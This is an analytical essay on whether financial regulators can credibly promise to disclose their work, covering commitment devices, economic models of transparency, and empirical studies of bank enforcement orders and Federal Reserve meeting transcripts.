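Agencies often limit their own discretion when no law requires it. Elizabeth Magill's *Agency Self-Regulation* (2009) collects examples from the US government. The Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice publish guidelines on how they use their powers over mergers. The Social Security Administration wrote rules that broke the question of whether someone is disabled into a series of more objective ones. The Food and Drug Administration chose to invite public comment on its guidance documents. But agencies in similar positions behave differently. The Federal Communications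 Commission, which also reviews certain mergers, had issued no comparable guidelines.

Most of Magill's explanations for why officials bind themselves have little to do with letting the public watch. Senior officials use written rules to control subordinates, who may make thousands of decisions a month. A firm rule lets outsiders plan around the agency's policy. It can also make that policy harder for the next administration to reverse, and it gives officials a reason to refuse a politician who wants an exception. Magill also lists reputation among the benefits.

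A promise to publish an agency's own deliberations serves these purposes less well. For example, a rule that made examiners write down their reasons would help their superiors control them, but the superiors could read the reasons without publishing them. Magill also notes that a written policy attracts attention and may provoke objections, so agencies sometimes prefer to avoid attention. Her examples are good evidence that agencies will voluntarily give up some discretion, but much weaker evidence that they will give up secrecy.

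### What makes a promise costly to undo

An official who wants others to believe a disclosure promise can back it in several ways. The table ranks them from easiest to hardest to undo. The order is approximate, since a president's famous pledge may be harder to abandon than an obscure regulation.

| Device | How the agency can get out of it | Who can make that costly |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement | It stops complying or announces a change | Journalists, politicians and anyone who remembers the promise |
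| Published policy | It issues a new policy | The same people, and sometimes a court that asks for an explanation |
| Contract clause | It renegotiates, ends the contract or lets it expire | The other party to the contract |
| Codified rule | It repeals the rule by the required procedure and gives reasons | Courts, both while the rule is in force and when they review its repeal |
| Statute | It persuades the legislature to change the law | Courts and a majority of legislators |

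A public statement works mainly through the embarrassment of breaking it. Posner and Vermeule compare it to a dieter telling friends that he is giving up dessert. The dieter's friends can see what he orders, but few people follow a bank supervisor closely enough to notice that a promised file never appeared. In the worked example, breaking the promise still yields the official 4 after subtracting 0.5 for embarrassment, which is more than the 3 from keeping it.

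A published policy is somewhat firmer, because outsiders can check officials' conduct against its exact terms. The 2001 memorandum from the White House's regulatory review office was such a policy, but a later head of the office could presumably have withdrawn it with another memorandum.

A contract clause gives one outsider a legal right to hold an agency to its commitment. For example, an agency could hire a university to review its closed examinations, agree to deliver the files by a fixed date, and allow the university to publish its findings. If the files did not arrive, the university could go to court. But US federal agencies usually keep the right to terminate a contract for their own convenience, and normally only the other party can enforce the contract. If that party is a firm the agency supervises, both sides may prefer to ignore the clause.

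If an agency codifies its commitment as a rule, as the Federal Reserve has proposed to do for disclosures about its stress tests, courts can enforce it. Under the Accardi principle in American law, an agency must follow its own regulations while they are in force. The principle is named after a 1954 Supreme Court case. The Attorney General had issued regulations giving the Board of Immigration Appeals discretion over certain deportation decisions, and the Court held that he could not then dictate the board's decision.

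Magill thinks the principle makes an agency's promises more credible because the agency does not control their enforcement. It can even let courts review decisions they would otherwise leave alone. In 2001 a federal appeals court reviewed the Interior Department's refusal to recognise a group as an Indian tribe. The judge wrote that courts would not normally decide such a question, but that the department had written regulations with criteria a court could apply. An agency could also use the principle to make its inaction reviewable. Courts generally do not review a decision not to enforce a law, but they may if the agency has adopted a rule about when it will act.

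The Accardi principle also has gaps, at least as Magill described the law in 2009. Courts reliably enforced only legislative rules, which have the force of law. Whether they would enforce policy statements and manuals was harder to predict. The Supreme Court had also allowed agencies to relax procedural rules meant only for the orderly conduct of business, unless this caused someone substantial prejudice. In 1979 it held that agencies had to follow their own rules only where the rules affected individuals' rights.

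Magill considers this exception fairly unimportant, because an agency seldom needs to make a credible promise about rules whose breach hurts nobody in particular. Disclosure may be a counterexample, because if a supervisor fails to publish an examination file, the loss falls on the public in general, and it may be hard to find anyone with standing, a stake in the dispute that a court will recognise. The bank has an obvious stake but will probably prefer that the file stay unpublished. An agency that wanted courts to enforce its promise could write the rule so that any person may demand the file after a certain date. Anyone the agency refused would then at least have a personal complaint, though a court might still doubt that a regulation alone can create such a right.

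An agency can also repeal its rule, but it must then follow the required procedure and defend the change in court with reasons that are not arbitrary and that it gave at the time. In the worked example, a repeal that lowers the official's payoff by 2 is enough to protect the promise, because breaking the promise would yield only 2.5, but a reduction of 1 is too small.

During the Watergate scandal, a Justice Department regulation governed the work of Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor investigating President Nixon. Nixon had Cox dismissed in October 1973 anyway, and public anger forced him to accept a successor. The Supreme Court held in 1974 that the executive branch had to respect the regulation as long as it remained in force. A court could enforce the regulation, but as Posner and Vermeule point out, only the threat of political backlash can protect such a rule from repeal.

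A statute is the hardest device to undo, because the agency cannot repeal it alone. The agency cannot pass one either, so its head can only ask the legislature for a law that will constrain her and her successors. A statute also depends on politics, since a later majority may want to change it. Levinson (2011) treats this as a general difficulty that affects even constitutions, and asks what keeps opponents from overturning legal and political arrangements.

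The more durable devices matter most when one official replaces another. A successor did not make the original promise, so breaking it does less damage to their reputation. The law could let each new administration start without its predecessor's commitments, as Magill observes, which would make agencies more responsive to elections but less stable. Binding a successor on disclosure is less worrying than binding them on policy, because a new agency head could still supervise banks strictly or leniently but would have to let people see which approach they chose.

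None of these devices proves that a released file is the one officials actually used, a problem better suited to cryptographic commitments.

### The case for compelling disclosure

Some critics think only outsiders can force an agency to disclose what matters, because the agencies most in need of scrutiny will never promise to do so. Posner and Vermeule themselves make part of this argument when they criticise the legal scholar Neal Katyal, who wanted presidents to accept stronger internal checks, including more protection for civil servants. They object that Katyal seemed to assume presidents want as much power as possible, and that such a president would never adopt his proposals. Similarly, although a disclosure promise can help a good official show good intentions, it does not restrain a bad official who refuses to make one.

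American merger control provides some evidence of how much agencies explain when they are largely free to decide. The legal scholar Warren Grimes examined the key merger decisions of the FTC and the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in fiscal years 1998 to 2002 in *Transparency in Federal Antitrust Enforcement* (2003). The FTC gave at least a minimally adequate explanation in 56 percent of them and the Antitrust Division in only 21 percent.

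These percentages depend on Grimes's standard of adequacy, which he calls generous. Even the explanations he judged adequate consistently left out near misses, in which staff found a real competition concern but decided it was too weak to justify action. Neither agency routinely explained why it had let a merger go ahead, even after a long investigation. Outsiders were therefore more likely to spot excessive enforcement than neglect.

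The two agencies may differ in how much they disclose partly because they are organised differently. Any of the FTC's five commissioners could publish a statement of disagreement, while the Antitrust Division had no existing way to disclose its analysis of disputed issues. Giving officials who disagree the right to say so publicly may be more useful than a general promise of openness.

Outside requests had a limited effect. The House Judiciary Committee held hearings in the 1980s and asked both agencies, as an experiment, to supply more information about merger decisions. In 1989 an American Bar Association task force recommended that the Antitrust Division report on them every year, but nothing came of it. But Grimes credits the FTC's chairman at the time he was writing with useful first steps, so voluntary improvement was possible.

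Court cases once made more of the reasoning about mergers public. Before the late 1970s, the agencies mostly challenged mergers that companies had already completed. The companies often fought back in court, and judges wrote opinions that anyone could read and criticise. A new system then required companies to notify the agencies in advance, so officials could try to block a merger before it happened. Most companies facing a challenge began to settle or give up. The new system led to no substantive Supreme Court decision on a merger in its first 25 years.

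This history fits the worked example rather well, although Grimes does not put it in those terms. Congress gave the agencies a wider mandate without asking for much disclosure in return, so they then had little to gain from promising to disclose more. If this is right, the low disclosure rates suggest that officials are unlikely to bind themselves once they have the powers they want, but do not show that officials will never do so.

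Freedom of information law applies whether or not an agency promises to disclose anything, but it works poorly for bank supervision. The US law exempts bank examination reports and related records, and it lets agencies withhold much of their internal deliberation for 25 years. It also covers only records that exist, so it reveals little about decisions not to act.

Legislators can summon officials and demand documents, but they are busy and tend to become interested after a disaster. They also rarely have the expertise to tell a reasonable supervisory judgement from a poor one.

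The economists James Barth, Gerard Caprio and Ross Levine proposed an institution to fill this gap in their 2012 book *Guardians of Finance*. They argued that regulators in several countries had enough power, and often enough information, to prevent much of the damage of the 2007–2009 financial crisis, but failed to act. They thought regulators tend to gradually adopt the views of the financiers around them, even when nobody is corrupt, and that giving the same regulators more power would not solve this.

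Their proposed body, the Sentinel, would be a permanent group of experts with the right to obtain any information it needed to evaluate financial regulation. It would report regularly to the legislature and the public but have no power to write or enforce rules. It would therefore have no regulatory decisions of its own to defend, and banks would have less to gain by courting it. The economists also wanted senior members to serve long terms and face restrictions on later work in finance.

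Supporters of the Sentinel would say that a self-binding promise lets the agency choose what outsiders can examine. It can promise to publish the files that will probably make it look competent, and try to get out of the promise when an embarrassing file comes up. On this view, the worked example is too optimistic because it treats disclosure as a single number, when an official might raise the chance that outsiders see one kind of neglect but leave another completely hidden.

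Defenders of self-binding can reply that a right to demand records does not ensure that the records are informative. The Sentinel could obtain every email about a bank and still learn little if officials had made the decision in an unrecorded conversation. An agency that has won wider powers by promising to keep good records has more reason to do so.

The Sentinel would also be another group of officials whom outsiders cannot easily judge. If it read confidential files and reported that supervisors had done well, the public would have to take its word. A legislature would have to create it, and politicians may not want anyone to expose lenient supervision, which is the same obstacle Kane's contracts face.

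### Combining promises with compulsion

A legislature can use an agency's self-interest by asking for a disclosure commitment before granting it new powers. The legislature could also let those powers expire after a few years unless it votes to renew them. In the worked example, an official who loses the wide mandate after breaking the promise gives up 2.5 in every later year for a single gain of 1.5. Most officials with a few years left in the job would not want that trade. This approach works best for a new agency that still wants more authority. For an old one, the legislature would have to put existing powers at risk, which it may be unwilling to do when banks could fail in the meantime.

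The renewal vote is only useful if legislators know whether the agency kept its promise. A body like the Sentinel could check this by comparing the published files with the unpublished ones. If the agency had withheld something it had promised to release, the Sentinel could report that without revealing the contents. This is a more modest job than judging all of financial regulation, and outsiders could more easily tell whether the Sentinel had done it.

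Legislators may also have to remove legal obstacles, since an agency can only promise to release what the law allows. Grimes asked Congress to amend the merger notification law so that the antitrust agencies clearly had the authority to publish explanatory opinions. He also thought that reform would fail without commitment from the agencies' leaders.

An agency that expects a statute on disclosure may volunteer a promise first so that it can write the terms. The danger is that it will offer a weak promise to head off a stronger law. A legislature could respond by requiring a minimum, such as a date by which every examination file must become public, and leaving agencies free to promise more.

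Outsiders would learn little about an official's motives from compliance with the required minimum, because careful and careless officials alike would have to comply. By Posner and Vermeule's reasoning, an agency's promise to disclose more than the minimum would be informative, provided that a careless official would find the extra disclosure too burdensome to copy.

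## Whether publication improves officials' conduct

Bargaining with an agency for disclosure is of little use unless disclosure changes what its officials do. The earlier payoff example assumed that officials take more care when outsiders are more likely to notice neglect. One economic theory supports this assumption, but in others, an audience makes some decisions worse.

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) summarises the theories on both sides before testing them on the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US interest rates. The case for publication draws on a model by the economist Bengt Holmström, in which people work partly to build a reputation for ability and work harder when outsiders can measure their results more precisely. Economists call this the discipline effect. It should be strongest for newcomers, because outsiders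 know least about them and a good result can still change opinions.

The discouraging theories also start from officials' concern for their reputations. Officials unsure of their ability may go along with their colleagues, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with others. Those confident of their ability may instead exaggerate their disagreements to look clever. Nervous officials could also act only on problems that everyone can see, or write documents to withstand criticism rather than to inform. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told a congressional committee in 1993 that publishing the FOMC's debates could reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

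### When it hurts to see an expert's decision

In *The wrong kind of transparency*, the economist Andrea Prat (2005) asked when an employer is worse off for knowing more about an expert. In Prat's model, the expert has private evidence, makes a decision, and wants people to think well of his ability, which he does not know himself. Outsiders may see his decision, its outcome, or both. If they see the outcome, he has a reason to get the decision right, but if they see the decision, he also has a reason to do what people expect of an able expert, even when his own evidence favors a different choice.

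In a hypothetical example, one bank in five is weak and half of all examiners are able. Able examiners always read the evidence correctly, and the others read it correctly 70 percent of the time. If an examiner sees signs of trouble at a bank, the bank is about 59 percent likely to be weak, so he should raise the alarm. But able examiners see trouble at 20 percent of banks and the less able at 38 percent, so raising an alarm makes an examiner seem less likely to be able.

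Outsiders initially think there is a 50 percent chance that the examiner is competent, and they expect examiners to report what they see. The table shows how likely they will think it is afterwards that he is competent, averaged over the possible outcomes for the bank.

| What outsiders see | If he raises the alarm | If he keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Only his decision | 34 percent | 56 percent |
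| Only whether he was right | 34 percent | 24 percent |
| Both | 34 percent | 24 percent |

When outsiders see only the decision, the examiner protects his reputation by keeping quiet. If every examiner does this, they are right about 80 percent of banks instead of a possible 85 percent. Outsiders also stop learning which examiners are able, because they all make the same report. Both problems occur in Prat's model.

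Telling outsiders how the bank turned out removes the harm in this example, but not in every case. Suppose instead that every examiner spots every weak bank, and that the less able ones also see trouble at 45 percent of sound banks. Catching a weak bank then does nothing for an examiner's reputation, because any examiner would have caught it, but correctly passing a sound bank improves it. An examiner who sees signs of trouble has a 53 percent chance of being right if he raises the alarm. Even though outsiders will learn the truth about the bank, his reputation would average 26 percent if he raised the alarm and at least 31 percent if he kept quiet. If outsiders learned only whether he was right, and not what he said, raising the alarm would be better for his reputation, which would average 32 percent, compared with 29 percent for keeping quiet.

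So the public can sometimes gain by promising not to look at an expert's decisions, which is the opposite of the promise Kane wanted. In an earlier version of the paper, Prat (2004) worked out which patterns of evidence make this true. He thought the result could help explain why mutual funds outperform pension funds, presumably because pension managers' clients watch individual investments more closely.

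Supervisors can't easily follow this advice. Revealing that an examiner was right about a particular bank usually reveals what the examiner said about it. The consequences of supervisory decisions also appear slowly, if at all, so an agency that publishes its decisions at once will give outsiders mostly the information that Prat worried about. Releasing a file some years later is safer, because outsiders can often compare the decision with what happened to the bank.

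Even information about consequences can do harm when one kind of mistake is more harmful than another, as Fox and Van Weelden show in *Costly transparency*. Earlier models had found that such information could only help. Suppose a bank is 40 percent likely to be weak, and missing a weak bank would do the public ten times as much harm as a false alarm. The public would want the alarm, but an official whose reputation depends on how often he is right would keep quiet, because the bank is probably sound.

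Outsiders cannot read the evidence behind the decision in any of these examples. If they could, they might forgive a false alarm that the evidence justified. This argument for publishing reasons along with decisions assumes that readers can tell good reasons from bad ones.

### Bank enforcement orders before and after 1989

Since 1966, American bank regulators have been able to issue formal orders that require a troubled bank to, for example, raise more capital or tighten its lending. They generally kept these orders confidential until August 1989, when Congress passed the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act (FIRREA), which required them to publish every final order. Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy used the change to study whether regulators behave differently when their orders are public.

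Kleymenova and Tomy (2019) first had to find the secret orders. *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* reports several failed freedom of information requests to the National Archives and the FDIC, the deposit insurer. But FIRREA also required regulators to publish a notice whenever they ended an order, even one that predated the law. Each notice gave the bank's name and the date of the original order, so the researchers could use the notices to identify the secret orders. They later collected some orders from 1983 and 1984 by hand at the National Archives, according to Chicago Booth, the business school where Tomy works.

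With these data they estimated how quickly a bank would receive an order given its finances at the time, and compared the years before FIRREA with the years up to 1997. According to Chicago Booth's summary of their July 2020 draft, before FIRREA a bank with more bad loans than three-quarters of its peers was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with more bad loans than only a quarter of them. Afterwards it was 1.75 times as likely.

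The size of this change is uncertain, because the 2019 draft put the two figures at 1.27 and 1.81, an increase twice as large as in the other draft. But both drafts show an increase, and the 2019 draft has similar results for other measures of a bank's health. Before FIRREA, a bank's capital made almost no difference to its chance of receiving an order. Afterwards, a well-capitalised bank was 0.55 times as likely to receive one as a poorly capitalised bank.

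Once the public could read regulators' orders, the average order also became 46 percent longer and contained more figures and more boilerplate. Its readability score implied that a reader needed another 5.5 years of education to understand it. Such scores mostly depend on the length of words and sentences, so a more precise legal document can also score badly. The added boilerplate is harder to excuse, and it suggests that some of the extra length was meant to protect the officials who wrote the orders. The earlier wording presumably comes from archived orders from 1983 and 1984, since a termination notice need not reproduce the original text, so some of the change may reflect drafting habits that were shifting regardless of publication.

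FIRREA changed much else in bank regulation, and Congress passed it during the savings and loan crisis, so regulators might have become stricter even if the orders had stayed secret. Kleymenova and Tomy (2021), in *Observing Enforcement*, tested whether the crisis or competition from savings and loan institutions could explain their results, and found that the results still held.

The study's best evidence that publicity mattered comes from local newspapers. A new legal power or a national change of mood should affect regulators everywhere, but publicity should matter more where the press is likely to report an order. After FIRREA, regulators were 40 percent more likely than before to issue orders in counties with higher news circulation, and they stepped in 31 percent faster. The researchers measured circulation by the number of newspapers relative to population, which is rough because a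 small county with two weekly papers can score higher than a city with one large daily.

The old orders are also an incomplete sample. The researchers could find an order through its termination notice only if it was still in force when the law passed, and the main database they used in 2019 listed only 193 such notices. They therefore went back only four years before the law, because banks usually took two to four years to resolve an order. They probably still missed short-lived orders, which would make regulators look less active before 1989 than they were. This is a reason to doubt the 2019 draft's estimate that regulators became five times as likely to issue an order. The bad-loan comparison is more reliable because it is made between banks within each period, but it could still be misleading if the missing orders went to different kinds of bank than the recorded ones.

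The published version, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022), keeps the main findings that regulators issued more orders, intervened sooner, and relied more on public signals. Whether this improved supervision is less clear. Acting sooner on bad loans looks like the discipline effect, and Kane's duty of prompt corrective action requires it. But relying on public signals could also be a way for regulators to avoid criticism. Outsiders will ask why a regulator did nothing about a bank whose published accounts look terrible, but they can't ask about a problem that appears only in the confidential examination. The 2019 draft raises the possibility that regulators whose actions are public will collect less private information. A regulator who relied mainly on standard ratios could miss a weakness like Silicon Valley Bank's.

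Issuing more orders is not in itself an improvement either. In the 2019 draft, orders predicted bank failures much better after the law than before it. Regulators might have become better at identifying banks in real danger, but publication also drove depositors away from banks that received orders, which can cause failures.

### Federal Reserve debates before and after 1993

Federal Reserve staff began taping FOMC meetings in the 1970s to help them write the minutes. Before erasing the tapes, they typed up nearly verbatim transcripts, which they kept. Most committee members believed the tapes were erased and did not learn about the transcripts until October 1993, when Representative Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open. The committee soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to new ones.

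This history is unusually good for research because Hansen and colleagues could compare what members said when they thought their words would never become public with what the same people said after the change. They studied the four years on either side of the change and focused on the 19 members who were serving when it happened.

At every meeting, members discussed interest rates in two stages. They first described the economy, usually from material they had spent weeks preparing. They then debated what to do, after Greenspan had announced his view. The researchers expected any extra preparation to show up mainly in the economic discussion, and any pressure to conform in the policy debate.

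Some of their measures are simple counts of words, questions and numbers. For others, they used an algorithm that groups words that tend to occur together into 40 topics, then measured how wide a range of topics each member covered and how closely a member's topics matched the committee's. To measure dissent, they started with an economist's hand-coded record of who had disagreed with Greenspan aloud, and used it to estimate from the topics in each speech how likely the speaker was to dissent.

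Comparing all members before and after shows that, in the policy debate, they made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions, but used 30 percent more words. Members may have stopped arguing and started reading speeches, but there are other possible explanations. The Federal Reserve had also begun to edit the transcripts lightly, which might have removed short interruptions, and the economy had changed.

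The researchers therefore rely more on a comparison between newer and more experienced members. A recession or a change in editing should affect both groups. If members were protecting their reputations, the newer ones should have changed more. The table shows how much more a newcomer changed than a colleague with 20 more years in the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the committee's average before November 1993. An asterisk marks statistically significant results at the 5 percent level.

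| Measure | Economic discussion | Policy debate |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48* | +78* |
| Share of time on data | +24* | +6 |
| Statements made | −6 | −34* |
| Questions asked | −3 | −52* |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5 | +9* |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5* |

The evidence for discipline is that newcomers brought more data to the meetings. In the economic discussion, they also raised topics their colleagues were not already covering, which suggests they had prepared more.

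One of the study's checks weakens this evidence somewhat. It assumes that the change happened in October 1990 and repeats the analysis on the earlier meetings. The estimated effect on numbers in the economic discussion was 47.5 percent, almost the same as the estimate for the real change. It was not statistically significant, and the effect on time spent on data went the other way, so the study reasonably treats it as noise. Still, a method that can produce an effect that large when nothing happened is not very precise. The increase in data topics and the wider range of subjects are better evidence than the count of numbers.

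In the policy debate, newcomers became more conformist, speaking less often, asking fewer questions and covering fewer subjects. Their estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan also rose slightly, but this result lost statistical significance when the researchers sorted the words into 70 topics instead of 40. The original hand-coded record gave no significant result either. Hansen and colleagues note that Ellen Meade and David Stasavage had earlier found less spoken dissent across the whole committee after the change, but they used a simple before-and-after comparison. The evidence that debate became less interactive is therefore stronger than the evidence that dissent declined.

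Hansen and colleagues weighed the two effects by measuring each member's influence, meaning how far other members later took up the topics that member had raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993. Their influence on Greenspan from one meeting to the next rose by between 1.6 and 12.4 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as important as conformity. This seems a fair reading, although people can take up a topic because it is safe or fashionable rather than informative. Hansen and colleagues do not claim that interest-rate decisions improved.

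Officials can also talk where nobody is recording them. Laurence Meyer, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, recalled that Greenspan visited the Washington-based governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. The presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks had less of this contact, and the results become stronger when the researchers exclude the governors. So private meetings probably don't explain the findings, but a transcript still won't include what officials settled beforehand.

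The Bank of England's interest-rate committee usually debated freely on the first day of each meeting and read out prepared positions on the second. In August 2015 the Bank made a sensible compromise by committing to publish transcripts of the second day only, after eight years. Members still have to give reasons that will stand up to later reading, but they can think aloud the day before. However, outsiders cannot see who changed whose mind. A bank supervisor could do something similar by publishing each examiner's written reasons and any written dissent but keeping staff discussions private.

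### Open data and answerable agencies

Both of these studies concern documents that recorded officials' own decisions or arguments. Agencies more often publish material that reveals little about either. In 2009, President Obama signed a memorandum promising unprecedented openness, and agencies later put thousands of datasets online. The legal scholar Jennifer Shkabatur argued in *Transparency With(out) Accountability* (2012) that this did little to make the agencies accountable.

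Shkabatur's main complaint is that agencies kept control of what they released. Each agency had to post "high-value" datasets on the government's Data.gov website, for example, but could choose which ones, so it could comply fully by publishing large amounts of harmless data. She calls such policies discretionary transparency. In her view, even mandatory transparency, where the law specifies what an agency must release, often failed. Few ordinary citizens comment on proposed regulations, for instance, and agencies respond mostly to the sophisticated comments of professional interest groups.

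Like Bovens, Shkabatur wants sanctions as well as explanations. She would require agencies to release structured information on how they reach decisions and how well they perform, and would back this with enforcement. Her article is a legal analysis of how these policies work and does not measure officials' conduct before and after, so it cannot show that open data had no effect on that conduct. But it identifies an obvious way for a disclosure promise to fail, since an agency that promises "openness" and chooses the documents later has committed itself to almost nothing.

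Publicity also doesn't keep supervisors active indefinitely. Enforcement actions by the three federal banking agencies averaged 341 a year in 2017–2019 and 263 a year in 2023–2025, according to a count by Brookings researchers reported in Banking Dive. The Federal Reserve's average fell from 81 to 42. FIRREA's publication rule applied throughout. The count does not show whether fewer banks deserved action, and one of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, took slightly more actions than before. But the Federal Reserve's fall of nearly half would be surprising if publicity alone kept regulators strict.

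### What would test a voluntary promise

The two main studies examine disclosure that was not voluntary. Congress required the bank regulators to publish, and the Federal Reserve agreed to publish its transcripts under political pressure. The studies are therefore evidence about the effects of publication, and only indirectly about the effects of choosing to commit to it. Officials who chose to disclose might write more frankly than those who were forced to, because they would have less to resent. Or the agencies that volunteer might be those that were already careful, so disclosure would improve their conduct little.

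In 1985, after a wave of bank failures, the FDIC proposed to publish its enforcement orders voluntarily. Banks objected that this would cause runs. Only 57 of the 768 letters the FDIC received supported the idea, and the proposal stalled until Congress made disclosure compulsory four years later. An agency willing to disclose may still give up when the firms it supervises object.

A better test would randomise which teams' promises take effect. A large supervisory agency could invite its examination teams to promise to release their files after three years, with each team leader losing part of their pay if the team broke the promise. The agency would then randomly divide the teams that agreed into three groups. The first group's promise would take effect immediately. Headquarters would instead order the second group to release the same files, with the same penalty. The third group would wait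 several years before starting. Teams that declined would carry on as before.

Outside examiners would then read files from every team, including the unpublished ones, without knowing which group each came from or whether the bank had later failed. They would judge whether each team had noticed the problems shown in the evidence and acted on them in time. If the teams bound by their own promise did better than the teams under orders, the promise would have improved conduct beyond the effect of publicity. If the teams under orders did better than the volunteers still waiting, publicity would have helped even without a promise in force. A difference between the waiting volunteers and the teams that declined would suggest that willingness to promise is a sign of a careful official, as Posner and Vermeule's argument implies.

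The experiment would test examiners but not the heads of agencies, who have more to hide and more power to change the rules. It would also miss anything a team never wrote down. The supervisor could partly correct for this by having the outside examiners inspect a sample of the banks and compare their findings with the team's file.

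## Whether supervisors can disclose their work without damaging it

When the FDIC proposed in 1985 to publish its enforcement orders, banks objected that this would cause bank runs. They had their own reasons to prefer secrecy, but they could still have been right. An agency that wants outsiders to judge it still has to ask whether publication would damage its work.

### The case for confidentiality

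Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. Its loans will bring in $105 million if it waits for borrowers to repay, but only $85 million if it has to sell them this week. If depositors keep their money in the bank, it can pay everyone. If they all withdraw at once, it runs out after paying 85 percent of what it owes. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw first, even if she thinks the loans are good.

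A published warning could start such a run even when the examiner is mistaken. In the earlier example of an examiner with imperfect evidence, 59 percent of the banks that looked troubled were really weak. Publishing every warning at once would also expose the other 41 percent, which were sound, to runs. Deposit insurance helps, but it covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above that limit.

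Secrecy did not prevent the run on SVB, however, which began after the bank itself announced a loss on its securities and a plan to raise capital. Depositors learned of years of accumulated risk in about two days. Official bad news also does not always cause panic. In 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators tested 19 large banks and announced that ten of them together needed about $75 billion more capital. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr 2025), a speech by the former vice chair for supervision, who was at the Treasury in 2009, describes that exercise as an improvised measure to reverse a loss of confidence. It probably worked partly because the Treasury stood ready to supply the missing capital. A supervisor without that backing has more reason to be careful about disclosing bad news.

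Publication could also make banks less frank with supervisors. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) describes supervision as a continuing exchange, in which dedicated teams at the largest banks discuss matters that no statute or regulation mentions. Most of what supervisors tell a bank in this exchange is not legally binding. Examiners could still demand records, but they cannot easily make a risk manager volunteer her doubts about the bank's own model. If she expects her remarks to be published, she may bring a lawyer or say less.

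The remaining objection to disclosure is gaming: a firm that knows a test in advance can prepare to pass it without becoming any safer. Tests of AI systems have the same problem. Gaming matters little for an ordinary bank examination, which has no fixed set of questions, but it matters a great deal for the Federal Reserve's stress test.

### Confidential supervisory information

American bank regulators deal with the first two worries by keeping almost everything about a particular bank secret. Under the Federal Reserve's rules, confidential supervisory information includes examination reports, ratings, informal agreements and anything derived from them. The bank's ordinary business records do not become confidential just because an examiner has a copy.

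The bank cannot waive the secrecy of its examination report, which belongs to the Federal Reserve even when it is in the bank's own files. Managers may show the report to the bank's directors and staff and, under certain conditions, to its lawyers and auditors, but they need permission to show it to most other people. The Federal Reserve can release the report, as it did with the Silicon Valley Bank documents.

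These rules keep the examiner's response confidential, along with the bank's weakness. The informal agreement that examiners spent seven months drafting for SVB would have been confidential even if they had delivered it. A bank cannot publish a letter from its examiner that it considers unreasonable, and it has no wish to publish evidence that its examiner is lenient. Outsiders therefore hear from neither side, which protects examiners who have done poor work.

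The reasons for secrecy also weaken with time, although the rules have no general expiry date. Depositors can't run on a bank that has already closed. News about it might still frighten depositors at similar banks or make managers elsewhere more guarded, but these risks are smaller than the original one. An inspector general already has to review the supervision of a bank if its failure costs the insurance fund more than a set amount. So outsiders learn most about the supervision of banks that failed, and very little about that of banks that survived, including those that survived by luck.

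### Tarullo's proposals

Even if supervisors opened their files, readers would need a standard to judge them by. Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank regulation for most of the decade after the financial crisis, thinks they have none. Congress told the agencies to keep banks safe and sound but never specified how safe, so almost any bank failure can count as a failure of supervision. The standard cannot be complete safety, because a bank that took no risk could hold only government bonds and would make no loans.

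He points out that more detailed regulation has made this worse. When there were few rules, supervisors decided how much risk to accept in return for more lending. Now that choice is built into the rules on capital and liquidity. He asks what it means to say that supervisors failed at SVB and the other two large banks that collapsed in 2023 if those banks mostly complied with the rules.

Tarullo proposes that supervisors should maintain the trade-off between lending and risk already in the rules. Besides finding violations, they should look for activities that comply with the rules but defeat their limits on risk, whether or not the bank intends this. SVB's large exposure to rising interest rates is an example. An outsider with the file could then ask whether the bank was taking more risk than the rules meant to allow, and whether its examiners noticed. Answering would still require judgement,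 but the question is narrower than whether the bank was "safe".

He doubts that the agencies can do this work reliably. Banks' balance sheets are hard to read, so agency heads have trouble monitoring their own examiners, and Congress and the public have trouble monitoring the agency heads. When headquarters standardises examiners' work in response, it can discourage the judgement that made them useful and burden banks with unnecessary demands. Publication could have the same effect if examiners started writing every file to fit a checklist, as the longer and more formulaic enforcement orders after 1989 suggest they might.

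Tarullo thinks a series of small reforms might help a little and may be worth adopting in the short term. He thinks improving expertise, monitoring and incentives would take larger changes, and that some existing proposals for these fail for practical and structural reasons. He suggests that artificial intelligence may ultimately be the best option. He concedes that this may seem fanciful, but points to rapid improvements in AI and banks' growing use of it to manage risk. Such systems might help agency heads check on examiners, but they would not by themselves make anything public, because the agency would still decide what to release.

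### How the stress test sets capital

The Federal Reserve's annual stress test is the best current example of a supervisor promising to disclose how it works. The test estimates how much a large bank would lose in a severe recession. Officials write a scenario, with paths for unemployment, house prices and other variables, and run it with each bank's data through the Fed's own models, which project the bank's revenue, losses and capital. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the Fed to run the test and publish a summary of the results.

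Capital here mainly means shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or other creditors suffer. The usual measure, the common equity tier 1 ratio, divides this capital by the bank's assets after weighting them for risk. Since 2020 the results have also set part of each large bank's capital requirement, called the stress capital buffer. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the calculation, which can be written as:

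Buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends as a share of risk-weighted assets

For example, take a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets and planned dividends equal to 0.4 percent of them. If its capital ratio falls from 12 percent to 9.2 percent in the test, its buffer is 2.8 percent plus 0.4 percent, or 3.2 percent. With the 4.5 percent minimum added, the bank must hold 7.7 percent, or $38.5 billion. The very largest banks must hold more. The required buffer is always at least 2.5 percent, and a bank that dips into its buffer faces limits on dividends and bonuses.

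So the models directly affect banks' finances. In this example, a model change that reduced the projected fall by one percentage point would free $5 billion, though the floor would stop the bank from claiming all of it.

### From secret models to a final rule

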